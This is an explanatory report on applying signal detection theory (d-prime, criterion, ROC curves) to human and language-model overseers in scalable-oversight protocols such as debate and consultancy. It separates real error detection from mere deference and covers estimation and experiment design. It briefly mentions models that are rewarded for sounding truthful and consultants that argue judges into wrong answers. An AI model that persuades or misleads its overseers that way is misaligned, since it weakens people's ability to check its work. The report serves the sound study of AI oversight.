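# Telling error detection from deference in weak overseers: d-prime, criterion and ROC analysis

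## Why accuracy cannot tell a checking overseer from an agreeing one

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person or model that accepts or rejects another model's output. The overseer is weak when the other model knows more or reasons better. For example, someone may ask a chatbot about a branch of law they never studied, or a developer may have a small model grade a large one's work. Researchers in scalable oversight look for procedures that still let a weak overseer reach reliable verdicts. They usually score a procedure by its accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct.

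An overseer can reach the same accuracy in different ways. It can examine each output and catch some of the mistakes, or it can accept nearly everything, in which case its accuracy is close to the model's own and does not come from checking. Here, deference means a tendency to accept the model's output whether it is right or wrong, and discrimination means the ability to respond differently to right and wrong outputs. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, measures them separately, using d-prime (d') for discrimination and the criterion (c) for the overseer's leaning towards acceptance or rejection.

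### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Much of the evidence on weak overseers comes from a few experimental protocols. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one of these, debate, in 2018. Two experts argue for opposing answers before the overseer, known in this literature as the judge. Each expert is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed alone.

In consultancy, one expert argues to the judge, without an opponent, for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge may ask questions before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of outputs. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training rewards the model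 for sounding truthful.

In open consultancy, the expert argues for the answer it would choose. The term comes from a 2024 proposal by Fabien Roger. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note that Roger's version also trains the expert on the judge's ratings, a step that later experimenters have mostly left out. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) created open consultancies by keeping only the ordinary consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the consultant model's own choice. On questions about a text that the judge could not read, the consultant's own choice was right 88% of the time. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would therefore have scored 88% in open consultancy and 50% in ordinary consultancy.

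According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. Everyday chatbot use is closer to the open version of consultancy, because nobody has told the model to be wrong half the time.

### Four outcomes and a worked example

Whatever the protocol, the output is right or wrong and the overseer accepts or rejects it, which leaves four possible outcomes.

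| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is right** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The signal the overseer is looking for is a wrong output, just as a radiologist's is a tumour. The hit rate (H) is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Textbooks call accepting a right output a "correct rejection", because the observer has rightly denied that a signal is there, but that name would be confusing here because the overseer has accepted the output. A positive criterion means the overseer leans towards accepting outputs, and a negative one means it leans towards rejecting them.

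Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 880 (88%) are right and 120 are wrong. The table below compares three imaginary overseers, using invented figures.

| Overseer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 120) | Right outputs accepted (of 880) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 880 | 88.0% |
| d' = 1, no bias (c = 0) | 83 | 608 | 69.1% |
| d' = 1, leaning heavily towards acceptance (c = 2) | 8 | 875 | 88.3% |

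Accuracy puts the overseer that checks nothing 19 points ahead of the one that catches 83 of the 120 mistakes. The unbiased overseer loses because it also rejects 272 right answers, and right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than seven to one. If it keeps the same discrimination but demands far stronger grounds before rejecting anything, its accuracy climbs to 88.3% while its catch falls from 83 mistakes to 8. Nearly the whole difference in accuracy therefore comes from where the overseer sets its threshold. (Whether so much deference is good policy depends on what each kind of error costs.)

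The ranking also depends on how often the model is right. If it were right only half the time, the same three overseers, working the same way, would score 50%, 69% and 53%.

Real experiments have the same problem. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people conversing with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. The people may have been checking the model's answers, but Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for some of the gain. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Someone who does that can outscore both the model and an unaided person without ever finding an error in an answer they could not have produced. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who took more than one turn of conversation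 were less likely to answer correctly. This correlation does not prove that participants deferred to the model, since harder questions may also have prompted longer conversations. But the original accuracy scores cannot rule it out, and Recchia and colleagues want researchers to test every oversight protocol against simple deference.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weak language models judge the answers of stronger ones. They scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because accuracy "would reward judges that default to one verdict". They were particularly wary of consultancy, which in their experiments raised agreement with the model indiscriminately. Macro-F1 scores the judge's handling of right outputs and of wrong outputs separately and averages the two. In the constructed example, macro-F1 is 0.47 for the overseer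 that accepts everything, 0.57 for the unbiased one and 0.53 for the one that leans heavily towards acceptance. This order is more sensible than the one accuracy gives, but two overseers with identical discrimination still get different scores, and the scores alone don't show why.

### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each output raises some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Suspicion can be plotted on a horizontal axis, increasing from left to right, with two bell curves of equal width above it. The left curve shows how suspicious correct outputs look, and the right curve shows the same for incorrect ones. The curves overlap because some correct outputs look odd and some incorrect outputs look fine. A vertical line marks the threshold, and the overseer rejects everything to the right of it.

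Each of the four outcomes is an area under one of the curves. The area under the wrong-output curve beyond the line is the hit rate, and the area under the right-output curve beyond the line is the false-alarm rate. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d'. The distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the line is c, which is positive when the line is to the right of that midpoint.

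For the unbiased overseer in the example, the peaks are one standard deviation apart and the line is halfway between them, so the overseer rejects 69% of the wrong outputs and 31% of the right ones. Moving the line two standard deviations to the right, without moving the curves, reduces these rates to 7% and 0.6%. If an overseer cannot tell good work from bad, its two peaks coincide, and no placement of the line can separate right outputs from wrong ones. A more capable overseer or better evidence can move the peaks further apart, while instructions and incentives can move the line.

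Showing equal numbers of right and wrong outputs removes the reward for blanket acceptance, but accuracy still mixes an overseer's ability to detect errors with its readiness to accept outputs. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example in which two people study 25 faces and then try to tell them from 25 new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, for an accuracy of 84%. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old, for an accuracy of 74%. Both have a d' of 2, so they discriminate old from new equally well, and their accuracy differs only because the second is readier to say "old". Wixted adds that percent correct depends on theoretical assumptions just as d' does, but that its assumptions are harder to see.

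The assumptions behind d' are also questionable. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, and that the overseer forms an impression of every output. An overseer that sometimes copies the model's answer without looking at it violates the last assumption.

### From psychophysics to the oversight of AI

Signal detection theory grew out of the problem of finding faint signals in noise. A radar operator has to decide whether a mark on the screen is an aircraft, and a volunteer in a psychophysics laboratory has to decide whether a tone sounded. Gustav Fechner had proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels slightly different from one lift to the next, so people comparing two weights make errors without guessing. In the early 1950s psychologists and statisticians developed this idea into a general method, which David Green and John Swets set out in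 their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Medical researchers adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s to assess diagnostic tests, mainly through the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (*Minds and Machines*, 2024), Langer, Baum and Schlicker proposed signal detection theory as a general framework for human oversight. Laws and ethical guidelines call for "effective" oversight, and they argue that this depends crucially on detecting errors reliably. They separate a person's sensitivity, the ability to discriminate errors from correct outputs, from response bias, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence for one. They count unfair outputs as errors as well as inaccurate ones, but someone has to choose a standard of fairness before a verdict about unfairness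 can be scored as a hit or a false alarm. The article also gives examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect sensitivity or response bias, but it reports no measurements of either.

An informal 2025 proposal would have debate judges rate the truth of each subclaim and state their confidence, so that one debate provides many trials instead of a single verdict.

Researchers have begun to apply signal detection theory to people overseeing AI. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people confirmed or rejected information that an AI system had extracted. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework of Langer and colleagues to ten existing datasets in which people received AI advice on matters such as skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews. When the AI system disagreed with a person's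 first judgement, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. If a wrong output is the signal, then H = 0.80 and F = 0.66, which gives a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63 (own calculation; both rates are model estimates pooled across datasets, so a simple interval from trial counts does not apply). The paper instead counts following correct advice as the hit, which leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c. These people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and when the advice contradicted them they leaned towards rejecting it rather than deferring.

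A change in criterion can also leave accuracy unchanged. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, either unaided or with one of four kinds of AI help. They found no significant difference between the groups in accuracy or d'. But people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working unaided. The signal was the theme, not an AI error, so the result does not measure deference directly. It does show that an interface can change which errors people make while their overall performance looks the same.

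When language models acted as overseers in one study, their accuracy fell mainly because they became readier to report faults, not because they got worse at detecting them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 19 restaurant recommendations to audit, each in a correct version and in one that broke a single user requirement. The models were always shown the customer review that exposed the fault, but the accompanying account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work varied. Where the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no such account to 0.70 with the most elaborate one. The hit rate stayed at 0.99 or above, while the false-alarm rate rose from 0.39 to 0.60 and the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The overseers had become more suspicious, whereas people usually fear that a persuasive explanation will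 make an overseer too trusting.

The reported d' values for those two conditions, 2.42 and 2.68, are less reliable than the shift in false alarms. Five models, 19 items and three runs make 285 wrong recommendations per condition, so the 1.4% miss rate without an account amounts to four misses (own calculation). With the most detailed accounts there were no misses, and when an overseer misses nothing, the estimate of d' depends heavily on the statistical correction for perfect scores. The errors were also so easy to see that the results cannot show how the same models would handle a well-hidden one.

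## Computing d-prime and criterion from accept and reject verdicts

To convert H and F into d' and c, we measure suspicion in standard deviations from the midpoint between the peaks of the two bell curves. The curve for wrong outputs then peaks at d'/2, the curve for right outputs peaks at −d'/2, and the threshold is at c.

The remaining calculations use two functions, Φ (phi) and z. Φ converts a distance from the mean, in standard deviations, into the share of a bell curve below that point, so Φ(0) = 0.50, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(−1.64) = 0.05. Its inverse, z, converts a share back into a distance, so z(0.05) = −1.64. In Excel z is NORM.S.INV, and in R it is qnorm.

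The overseer rejects a wrong output when suspicion exceeds c, a point that lies c − d'/2 above the peak of the wrong-output curve. The share of the curve beyond that point is 1 − Φ(c − d'/2), which by symmetry equals Φ(d'/2 − c). The same step for right outputs, whose peak is at −d'/2, gives the second equation:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this pair of equations for recognition memory, with old items in the place of wrong outputs. Taking z of both sides leaves z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first isolates d', and adding them isolates c:

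d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An overseer with a neutral threshold (c = 0) gets 60% of verdicts right when d' is 0.5, 69% when it is 1, 84% when it is 2 and 93% when it is 3. These equations convert two rates into two numbers, d' and c, so they fit any result perfectly. Accept/reject verdicts alone therefore cannot show that the two curves have unequal widths. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that testing for unequal widths requires graded ratings.

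### Conventions to check before comparing studies

The sign of c depends on what a study counts as the signal. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), an evaluation of 14 models that judge answers about images, counts accepting a correct answer as a hit, as Berger and colleagues did, so its positive c means a leaning towards rejection. Some papers also drop the minus sign from the formula. One way to check the sign is to compute c for an overseer that accepts nearly everything. Under this report's convention, it should be well above zero.

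Other studies report β, the ratio of the two curves' heights at the threshold. Its logarithm equals d' multiplied by c, so β is close to 1 whenever d' is close to zero, however biased the overseer is. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, asked 786 people which of their online teammates were AI agents. Participants labelled 217 of 685 AI teammates and 245 of 887 human teammates as AI. The researchers published a β of 1.065 and, on that basis, described the bias as slight. The same counts give a c of 0.54 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.60, own calculation), a marked reluctance to say "AI". Part of this reluctance comes from counting "not sure" answers as not saying "AI", but c is still 0.37 (0.30 to 0.44) without those answers.

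### A worked case: language-model judges that agree too readily

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged each piece of feedback, including their own, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Adding up their labels gives 5,973 pieces of feedback, of which 453 (7.6%) were invalid.

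Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, an asymmetry Jain and colleagues call "agreeableness bias". Both figures are limits, not the measured rates of any one judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a clear exception, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepting only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

Take a judge exactly at the limits, so that H = 0.25 and F = 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Then z(H) = −0.67 and z(F) = −1.75, which gives

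d' = −0.67 + 1.75 = 1.08

c = −½ (−0.67 − 1.75) = 1.21

The table compares this judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with a committee rule that Jain and colleagues recommend, which rejects when at least four of 14 votes are "invalid".

| Overseer | H | F | d' (95% interval) | c (95% interval) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at the reported limits | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.08 (0.94 to 1.22) | 1.21 (1.14 to 1.28) | 60.5% |
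| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.535 | 0.162 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.20) | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.51) | 68.7% |
| Four-vote veto | 0.309 | 0.045 | 1.20 (1.06 to 1.33) | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.16) | 63.2% |

(Own calculation of d', c and balanced accuracy from the published rates. The intervals assume 453 invalid and 5,520 valid pieces of feedback, all labelled and all independent. In fact the judges left about 9.7% of labels missing before repairs, and many pieces of feedback concern the same program, so the true intervals are wider.)

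The judge at the limits is strongly biased but not blind, since it rejects invalid feedback about six times as often as valid feedback. With a neutral threshold and the same d', its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on right and wrong outputs, would rise from 60.5% to 70.5%. It would catch about 319 of the 453 invalid items instead of 113. The price would be about 1,630 rejections of valid feedback instead of 221, and its plain accuracy would fall from 90.6% to 70.5%. (Accepting everything would score 92.4%.)

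Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost the same d' as this judge. Jain and colleagues observe that it rejects invalid feedback at a high rate but has the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback. A lower threshold for rejection produces both effects, so comparing H without F would make Gemini look like a better error detector than it is.

Judges within the published limits can differ greatly in discrimination. A judge that rejects 10% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback has a d' of 0.47, while one that rejects 25% of invalid feedback and 1% of valid feedback has a d' of 1.65. Both fit the description of "agreeableness", so a developer cannot tell from the label alone whether to move a judge's threshold or look for a better judge.

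### When a rate is 0 or 1

A deferential overseer often rejects no right outputs at all. Then F = 0, z(F) is minus infinity and d' is undefined. The usual remedy is to assume that a longer experiment would have turned up an exception. The log-linear correction adds half a rejection and one trial to each kind of output:

H = (wrong outputs rejected + 0.5) / (wrong outputs + 1)

F = (right outputs rejected + 0.5) / (right outputs + 1)

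Its proponents apply it to all the data, even when no rate is extreme. Another rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to calculate the rate.

Suppose an overseer sees 20 wrong and 20 right outputs, rejecting 8 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The table uses these invented figures and two variations on them.

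| Data and treatment | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 and 0 of 20, log-linear | 1.74 | 1.11 |
| 8 of 20 and 0 of 20, 1/(2N) rule | 1.71 | 1.11 |
| 8 of 20 and 0 of 20, zero replaced by 0.0001 of a rejection | 4.16 | 2.34 |
| 8 of 20 and 1 of 20, log-linear | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| 80 of 200 and 0 of 200, log-linear | 2.56 | 1.53 |

(Own calculation.)

The two standard rules nearly agree here, but that doesn't make the estimate reliable. One more false alarm lowers d' by half a point, and ten times as many trials at the same rates raise it by 0.8. The third row uses an absurdly small constant, which Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, tried alongside the usual half-trial to see how much an arbitrary choice can matter, and found that it mattered a great deal with small samples.

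In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, Hautus (1995) compared the two standard rules on simulated data. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and its bias was always toward underestimating d', whereas the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. Neither was accurate when the threshold was extreme. For observers with a true d' of 1 who said "yes" on 95% of the noise trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of only 0.56 from 100 trials.

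An overseer that rejects 5% of wrong outputs and 0.4% of right ones is the mirror image of that observer. Its true d' is 1, but with 50 outputs of each kind the estimate would also average 0.56, or 0.62 with the log-linear correction (own calculation). Heavy deference can therefore look like poor discrimination in a short experiment, even when every assumption of the theory holds.

Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, preferred to correct only the extreme rates, partly because an earlier critic had called the thresholds in Hautus's simulations unrealistic. A very deferential overseer produces such thresholds, though they may be unrealistic for volunteers listening for tones. The log-linear rule is therefore the safer default for oversight data, and a result that changes much when only the extreme rates are corrected needs more trials. Wixted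 argues that when many participants have rates of 0 or 1, the experimenter should fix the faulty procedure instead of switching to a measure that hides the problem.

### Standard errors and the number of trials

The standard formula for the uncertainty in d', which Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967, adds a term for each rate:

SE(d')² = H(1 − H) / [N(wrong) × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N(right) × φ(z(F))²]

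Here N(wrong) and N(right) are the numbers of wrong and right outputs, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the given point. Since c is minus half the sum of the same two z values, its standard error is half that of d'. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

We can check the formula against the data of Yan and colleagues, who report a d' of 0.117 with an interval from −0.007 to 0.257. The formula gives an interval from −0.014 to 0.249 (own calculation from the counts above), which is almost the same width.

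Miller found that this formula gives quite accurate intervals when each condition has at least 50 to 100 trials and the observed d' is no more than about 2.5. For smaller samples, Miller calculates the probability of every possible pair of counts and builds the interval from those probabilities. In simulations with 20 to 80 trials of each kind, Suero and colleagues found that the 1967 formula sometimes severely overstated the variance and that Miller's method did at least as well throughout.

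Researchers usually want to compare two conditions, such as two protocols or two interfaces. The next table shows how many wrong outputs each condition needs, along with an equal number of right ones, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 at the 5% significance level.

| d' in the first condition | c in the first condition | To detect a rise of 0.5 in d' | To detect a rise of 0.5 in c |
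|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 290 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 230 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 380 | 120 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,960 | 790 |
| 2 | 0 | 320 | 80 |
| 2 | 1 | 720 | 240 |

(Own calculation from the 1967 formula, rounded to the nearest ten. It assumes independent verdicts, and that the other measure stays the same.)

A change in c takes roughly a quarter to two-fifths as many trials to detect as an equal change in d'. An experiment can therefore easily be large enough to show that an interface made people more deferential but too small to show whether it also made them worse at spotting errors. A finding of "no significant difference in d'" means little without its confidence interval. Heavy deference further increases the number of trials needed, because the estimate of F then depends on a handful of rejections. In the row with c = 2, the smaller of the two figures is doubtful because 790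 right outputs would yield only about one false alarm in the second condition.

Conditions should also have similar numbers of trials. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which every participant had a true d' of 2.56, but half saw 20 trials of each kind and the other half saw 80. The group with fewer trials had a significantly higher average estimated d' in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

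### Repeated items and repeated overseers

All these formulas assume that verdicts are independent. But in most oversight experiments, each overseer judges many outputs and many overseers judge the same output. Some wrong outputs are hard for everyone to catch, so ten verdicts on one of them provide less information than ten verdicts on ten different outputs.

In the data of Jain and colleagues, the judges often missed the same items. If 14 judges each missed 75% of the invalid feedback independently, all 14 would miss the same item about 1.8% of the time (own calculation). In fact, at least 26% of the invalid items got past all 14 judges. These shared misses also help explain why the committee in the earlier table did so little better than a single judge. Fourteen independent judges, each with a d' of 1.08, would reach a d' of about 4 if they pooled their impressions perfectly.

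The usual correction divides the number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts per item and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same item. If ten people each judge the same 50 outputs and ρ is 0.2, their 500 verdicts count as about 179 independent ones. Verdicts by the same overseer are also correlated, because each person has their own threshold. A researcher can allow for both correlations by resampling whole overseers and whole items in a bootstrap, or by using standard errors clustered by overseer and item.

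Clustering corrects the interval around d' but does not remove the bias from pooling. Two overseers who both have a d' of 2, one with c = 1 and the other with c = −1, have hit rates of 0.50 and 0.98 and false-alarm rates of 0.02 and 0.50. Averaging these rates before computing d' gives 1.28 instead of 2. Differences between items also lower the pooled d'. If items vary in how suspicious they look, with a standard deviation of 1 on top of the ordinary noise, a d' of 1.5 for any given item falls to 1.06 in the pooled data (own calculations).

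Computing d' separately for each overseer avoids the first problem, but only when each has judged enough outputs. Yan and colleagues calculated individual values for participants who had made just two judgements each, and the average d' was −0.012, compared with 0.117 for the pooled data. With so few judgements, nearly every individual rate is 0 or 1, so each d' depends mostly on the correction applied to those rates.

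Regression deals with both problems. Give each wrong output the value x = +½ and each right one x = −½, and the two equations of the signal detection model become one:

z(probability of rejection) = −c + d' × x

Probit regression fits this equation. For one overseer and no other variables, it returns the same d' and c as the formulas. If a variable for the experimental condition is added, its coefficient measures the change in c, and the coefficient on its product with x measures the change in d'. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which tests when language models choose to act, plots how often a model says "yes" against the strength of the evidence and similarly pairs the curve's slope with d' and its crossing point with c.

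A hierarchical version lets every overseer and every item have its own threshold and d', and estimates how much these vary. The estimates for an overseer with few verdicts then draw partly on data from the other overseers. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for such models over the traditional separate calculation for each person, and supplies software for both.

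The simple formulas are enough for one overseer that judges each item once. A hierarchical regression is worth using when many people each judge a few outputs, when items recur across people, or when conditions contain different items. It helps little when the overseers are a handful of language models, because so few models provide little evidence about how models in general vary. In that case, it is better to estimate each model separately and limit the conclusions to the models tested.

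### How other indices move with the threshold

Most evaluations of overseers report some other index. Balanced accuracy is (H + 1 − F)/2. The difference H − F, also known as Youden's J, carries the same information on another scale, since balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. Macro-F1, which the previous section introduced, also depends on how many outputs are wrong. A' is an attempt to estimate the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of rates without assuming bell curves. When H is at least as large as F, its formula is

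A' = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

In the next table d' is always 1 and only the threshold moves.

| c | H | F | Balanced accuracy | H − F | Macro-F1, half the outputs wrong | Macro-F1, 12% wrong | A' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
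| 2 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

(Own calculation.)

Balanced accuracy falls almost to chance as the overseer becomes more deferential, and H − F loses five-sixths of its value. Macro-F1 is highest at a neutral threshold when half the outputs are wrong, but when 12% are wrong it is highest at c = 1 among these four thresholds, so changing the share of wrong outputs can reverse the ranking of two overseers. A' barely changes here, but at a higher d' of 2 it drops from 0.91 to 0.79 as c goes from 0 to 2. An overseer that rejects a single wrong output and no right ones always has an A' of at least 0.75.

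*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless recommends that index for choosing language-model judges, and the argument is sound for its purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. The difference between the rates a judge reports for two models is the true difference multiplied by H − F. The judge at the limits in *Beyond Consensus* would shrink a ten-point difference to 2.1 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would shrink it to 3.7, although they have the same d'. In 75% of 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked the models, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for accuracy.

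Those results concern a judge whose threshold is fixed. Two pairs of judges that Collot and colleagues use as examples, each tested on 1,000 samples, show what happens when the threshold varies. In both pairs, Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy.

| Task and judge | H | F | Balanced accuracy | d' (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, A | 63/83 | 133/917 | 0.81 | 1.75 (1.44 to 2.06) | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) |
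| Safety violations, B | 47/83 | 69/917 | 0.75 | 1.60 (1.30 to 1.90) | 0.63 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| Response format, A | 50/200 | 20/800 | 0.61 | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.54) | 1.31 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| Response format, B | 40/200 | 0/800 | 0.60 | 2.39 (1.57 to 3.21) | 2.03 (1.62 to 2.44) |

(Own calculation of d' and c, with the log-linear correction throughout.)

On safety violations, the two judges clearly differ in threshold, but their d' intervals overlap almost entirely. Most of Judge A's six-point lead would disappear if both had a neutral threshold. On response format, the order reverses. Judge B raised no false alarms in 800 samples, so its exact d' is uncertain. But the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate reaches only 0.46%, and even at that rate its d' would be 1.76. If the equal-variance model holds that far into the tails, Judge B is the better detector with the stricter threshold. Judge A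 is still the better choice for a developer who can't adjust the thresholds, but one who can should start with Judge B.

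## Setting up the trials: right and wrong answers, matched items and the choice of format

Researchers can calculate d' and c from any pair of rates, but how they set up the trials determines whether those rates describe the overseer or only the questions it happened to get.

### Include enough wrong outputs

A capable model makes few mistakes, so a researcher who simply collects its outputs has only a handful of trials from which to estimate the hit rate. Suppose an overseer with a d' of 1 and a neutral threshold gives 400 verdicts. The 95% interval for d' is ±0.26 if half of the outputs are wrong, but ±0.43 if only 10% are. Narrowing the wider interval to ±0.26 would take about 1,110 verdicts (own calculation from the 1967 formula). An equal split also works well for a deferential overseer. At c = 1 the ideal share of wrong outputs is about 40%, but using that share instead of 50% narrows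 the interval by less than 2%.

Having too few wrong outputs also makes comparisons between protocols unfair. A consultancy judge can then score well by always agreeing, but a debate judge cannot, because they face two opposing answers. In a reply to Fabien Roger's proposal, *Open consultancy*, one of the researchers behind the consultancy baseline gave this as the main reason for making half of the answers wrong.

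Recchia and colleagues used fewer wrong outputs to make the task more realistic. In the first of their two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. The resulting 192 wrong outputs are enough to estimate a pooled hit rate, but one per person gives almost no information about individuals.

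The same experiment shows why a researcher should score the output that the overseer saw. Recchia and colleagues classed the model as right or wrong by the answer it had given before the experiment, but participants then talked to it freely. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model's earlier answer had been wrong. The researchers read these conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had supported the right answer this time, so the participant had only agreed with it. In four more, the participant had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant. In 40, the participant had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Counting all 72 as hits would overstate how often people caught an error. In their second experiment, they showed participants an answer generated in advance, which removes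 the problem.

### Give every question a right and a wrong answer

If the wrong and right outputs answer different questions, a gap between H and F may reflect differences between the questions. For example, an overseer may reject the wrong outputs because they fall on a topic it knows. Kenton and colleagues avoided this by running every consultancy question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so that both rates came from the same questions.

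A language model can judge a question's right and wrong answers in separate conversations. People would remember the first answer, so half of them should see each question with its right answer and the other half with its wrong one.

Random assignment is a looser substitute for a balanced schedule. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used 21 human judges and drew the consultant's side at random for each judgement. A judge could therefore see more wrong cases than right ones, or the reverse, so the study computed each judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong consultancies and averaged the two. This corrects for unequal numbers but not for unequal difficulty. A judge whose wrong consultancies happened to fall on easy questions still looks perceptive. Judges differed far more in accuracy when the consultant was wrong than when it was right, and a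 balanced schedule would have shown how much of that spread came from the random assignment.

One trial can also influence the next. To avoid this, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had each person judge only one debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. However, a single verdict is not enough to estimate an individual's threshold. Most studies will do better to give each person many different questions in random order and handle the remaining dependence with a hierarchical regression.

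### Record the overseer's own answer first

An overseer that accepts a right answer may have known it was right or may have trusted the model, and a single verdict does not show which. If the researcher asks for the overseer's own answer before showing the model's, they can separate trials where the two answers agree from trials where they conflict. Accepting the model's answer requires a change of mind only when the two conflict. Recchia and colleagues asked people for an answer and a probability before showing them the model's answer. People were right 55% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing, so most of what they later got right must have come from the model.

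First answers also show how the groups differed before the experiment began. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Accuracy went from 63.2% to 70.1% among those who read debates, and from 61.4% to 60.0% among those in consultancy. Debate's final lead was about ten points, but nearly two of those were there at the start. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, on science and technology that few laypeople follow, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate's final lead of nine points understates the difference between the two formats, because the debate group started ten points behind.

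Carro and colleagues also arranged for about half of their judges to start from a wrong belief. This gives a researcher enough cases to see people talked out of errors as well as into them. The COVID-19 study found people being talked into errors in consultancy, where accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% among those who began with mainstream beliefs.

People may be less likely to change an answer once they have stated it. Having a separate group answer unaided, as in the direct question-answering baseline of Kenton and colleagues, avoids that risk. This shows how much overseers know on average, but not on which trials a particular overseer deferred. If the overseer is a language model, the researcher can avoid the risk and still identify those trials by asking for the unaided answer in a separate conversation.

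### Fix what the overseer believes about the error rate

The threshold that gives the highest accuracy depends on how often the model is right:

best c = ln(share right / share wrong) / d'

When half of the outputs are wrong, the best c is zero. For an overseer with a d' of 1, the best c is 1.10 when the model is right 75% of the time and 2.20 when it is right 90% of the time. An overseer that strongly favours acceptance may therefore be responding sensibly to its beliefs about the model. If two groups hold different beliefs about how often the model is right, their criteria will differ even if neither group is more credulous.

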